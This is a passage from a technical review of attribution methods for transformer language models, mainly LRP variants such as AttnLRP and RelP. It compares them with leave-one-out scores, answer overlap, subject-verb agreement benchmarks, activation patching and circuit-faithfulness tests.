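The Shapley values are complete and rank the words well for a test that removes several of them, but their correlation with the leave-one-out scores is as low as possible. The leave-one-out scores rank the least important word first. Film reviews are often very repetitive, so such cases are probably common in ordinary text.

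The two studies also used different models. BERT has no gated feed-forward layers, so the rules that gave AttnLRP about half of its advantage on Llama 2 do not apply. The comparison on BERT therefore mostly concerns attention. AttnLRP gives the values at every attention head only half of the relevance, which may explain part of its weaker agreement on BERT. A word whose content reaches the output through attention loses relevance compared with content that travels along the residual connection. In the earlier example of a single head, AttnLRP gave the values only half of their leave-one-out scores.

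### Overlap with the right answer

In question answering, attribution scores can be checked against the answer itself, which often appears in the text that the model has read. Achtibat and colleagues used SQuAD v2, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly. AttnLRP's highest-scoring token was part of the answer far more often than CP-LRP's on Mixtral 8x7b (96% against 50%), but only slightly more often on Flan-T5-XL (94% against 91%).

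The same experiments show that a method can score well on such overlap and poorly on faithfulness. Grad-CAM, which in this version weights the last attention map by its gradient, found the answer in 82% of cases on Mixtral and 81% on Flan-T5. But its ΔA for Llama 2 on film reviews was −0.82, well below that of random scores. Finding an answer in a passage may suit a method that follows the last attention map, whatever the rest of the model does. The results also depend on how overlap is measured. By intersection over union, AttnLRP scored 0.72 on Mixtral, below the 0.83 of AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time.

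Lee and Millan Arias evaluated DynamicLRP against both the model's answer and the correct one. For RoBERTa-large, the highest-scoring token was in the model's answer for 97.5% of questions and in the correct answer for 93.7%. For Flan-T5-large, the figures were 98.6% and 95.1%. An explanation should reflect the model's answer even when that answer is wrong, so the higher figures for the model's answers are encouraging.

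But these models answer by choosing a start and an end position in the passage, so the backward pass starts at the answer's tokens. Because residual connections link these directly to the same tokens in the input, some of the overlap may be automatic.

Arras and colleagues designed a test in 2025 that avoids this problem. A language model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". The correct form depends on the subject, here "keys", which may be some distance from the verb. The researchers explained the difference between the logits of the two forms, so a positive score is evidence for the form the model chose. They took 29,000 examples from real text, used a grammar parser to find each verb's subject, and evaluated only the examples the model got right.

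The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. "LRP, attention frozen" is CP-LRP with the identity rule for activation functions.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
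| Gradient alone | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP, attention frozen | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |

AttnLRP performed best on Llama 3.2, but on GPT-2 it ranked below both methods that freeze attention. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking differs between model families with such similar components.

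Conservation doesn't explain why some methods did better than others either. Like Llama 2, the Llama 3.2 models have no biases in their linear layers, so freezing attention should give almost complete scores, yet it lost to AttnLRP most clearly on these models. GPT-2 has biases that absorb relevance, and there freezing attention did better than AttnLRP. The best method on GPT-2, ALTI-Logit, traces the logit back through attention but stops at the feed-forward layers, so its token scores omit whatever those layers contribute. On BERT-base, the size of the gradient alone did as well as AttnLRP, although its scores aren't designed to sum to any particular total.

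Arras and colleagues used three other measures. Two of them gave mostly the same results as the table: mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the rank of the highest-ranked subject token, and relevance mass accuracy, which is the share of all positive relevance that falls on the subject. However, frozen attention scored slightly higher than ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 XL in relevance mass accuracy, at 0.407 against 0.402.

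Per-token accuracy gave a very different ranking. It counts a token as correct if it belongs to the subject and has a positive score, or lies outside the subject and has a zero or negative score. Gradient × input came first for every model, with values between 0.497 and 0.608, while random scores got about 0.5. LRP and AttnLRP got between 0.231 and 0.445. A model can reasonably use words outside the subject as mild evidence for the right verb form, but this measure counts any positive score on those words as an error.

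The annotations can also be wrong. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence, even if it belonged to a different verb. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit had a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 with those annotations, but Arras and colleagues measured 0.81 with the correct subjects. Correcting the annotations changed the score by more than the gap between many of the methods.

### Tests on internal components

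LRP also scores the units inside a model, which researchers can change directly to test their effect. Achtibat and colleagues did this with Phi-1.5, a small language model that completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic". AttnLRP identified a neuron in layer 17 that was also active in texts about cold weather. The researchers switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron, which LRP had marked as relevant in a sentence about children and sugar. The model then placed the bears in a candy store. This shows that the neurons can influence the output, but one example doesn't show how often LRP identifies the right ones, and amplifying a neuron far beyond its normal range is a crude test.

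*RelP* compares scores with interventions more systematically. Its standard is activation patching, which runs a model on one prompt, replaces the activation of one component with its value from another prompt, and records the change in the output. Doing this for every component is slow. A common shortcut, attribution patching, estimates the effect from the gradient:

(n_patch − n_original) · ∂f/∂n

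where n is the component's activation. *RelP* replaces the derivative with the LRP coefficient ρ, which is the number that gives the component's relevance when multiplied by its activation. To compute ρ, it freezes attention weights and normalization factors and uses the identity rule for activation functions and the half rule for gates. Both shortcuts need two forward passes and one backward pass.

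The test used 100 pairs of prompts in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The model has to name the recipient, and the second prompt of each pair swaps the two names. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the results of real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for *RelP*. *RelP* was also more accurate across the other seven models, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. The gains were large for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream, the running vector that each block adds to, and smaller for attention outputs.

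This is some of the strongest evidence that LRP's rules capture something real about a model, because it compares the scores with the effects of actual interventions. It is weaker evidence for conservation, because *RelP* multiplies ρ by a change in activation instead of the activation itself, so its scores do not add up to the output.

The earlier RMSNorm example suggests why the coefficients work so well. For x = (1, 7), the layer returns y₂ = 1.4. The derivative of y₂ with respect to x₂ is 0.004, while the coefficient with a frozen scaling factor is 0.2. We can compare their predictions for three replacements of x₂:

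| New value of x₂ | Actual change in y₂ | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted with the factor frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | −2.8 | −0.056 | −2.8 |
| 0 | −1.4 | −0.028 | −1.4 |
| 14 | 0.011 | 0.028 | 1.4 |

Freezing the factor gives the right answer when the replacement reverses or removes a value, but a very wrong one when it only makes the value larger. Swapping two names probably changes the direction of the model's internal vectors much more than their length, so freezing the factor would suit this task. The gradient could work better on a task where the patch mainly strengthens or weakens a feature.

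Jantsch and colleagues varied the share of relevance that goes to the content that attention moves, and found that the rule that suits input tokens may not suit internal components.

*RelP* also tests whether LRP can find a circuit, a small set of components that carries out a task by itself. The task was again agreement between subject and verb, this time in Pythia-70M. The components were features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active and more interpretable features. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, one replaces everything outside it with average activations and computes

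(L(C) − L(∅)) / (L(M) − L(∅))

Here L is a measure of performance on the task, C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced by its average. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. Research on circuits also uses the word "completeness", but to mean that the model performs poorly once the circuit has been removed.

About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whether they were selected with *RelP* or integrated gradients. About 1,500 single neurons were needed to explain half of the performance, and *RelP* selected neurons somewhat better than integrated gradients did. *RelP* needed a single backward pass for each explanation, while integrated gradients needed ten steps along its path.
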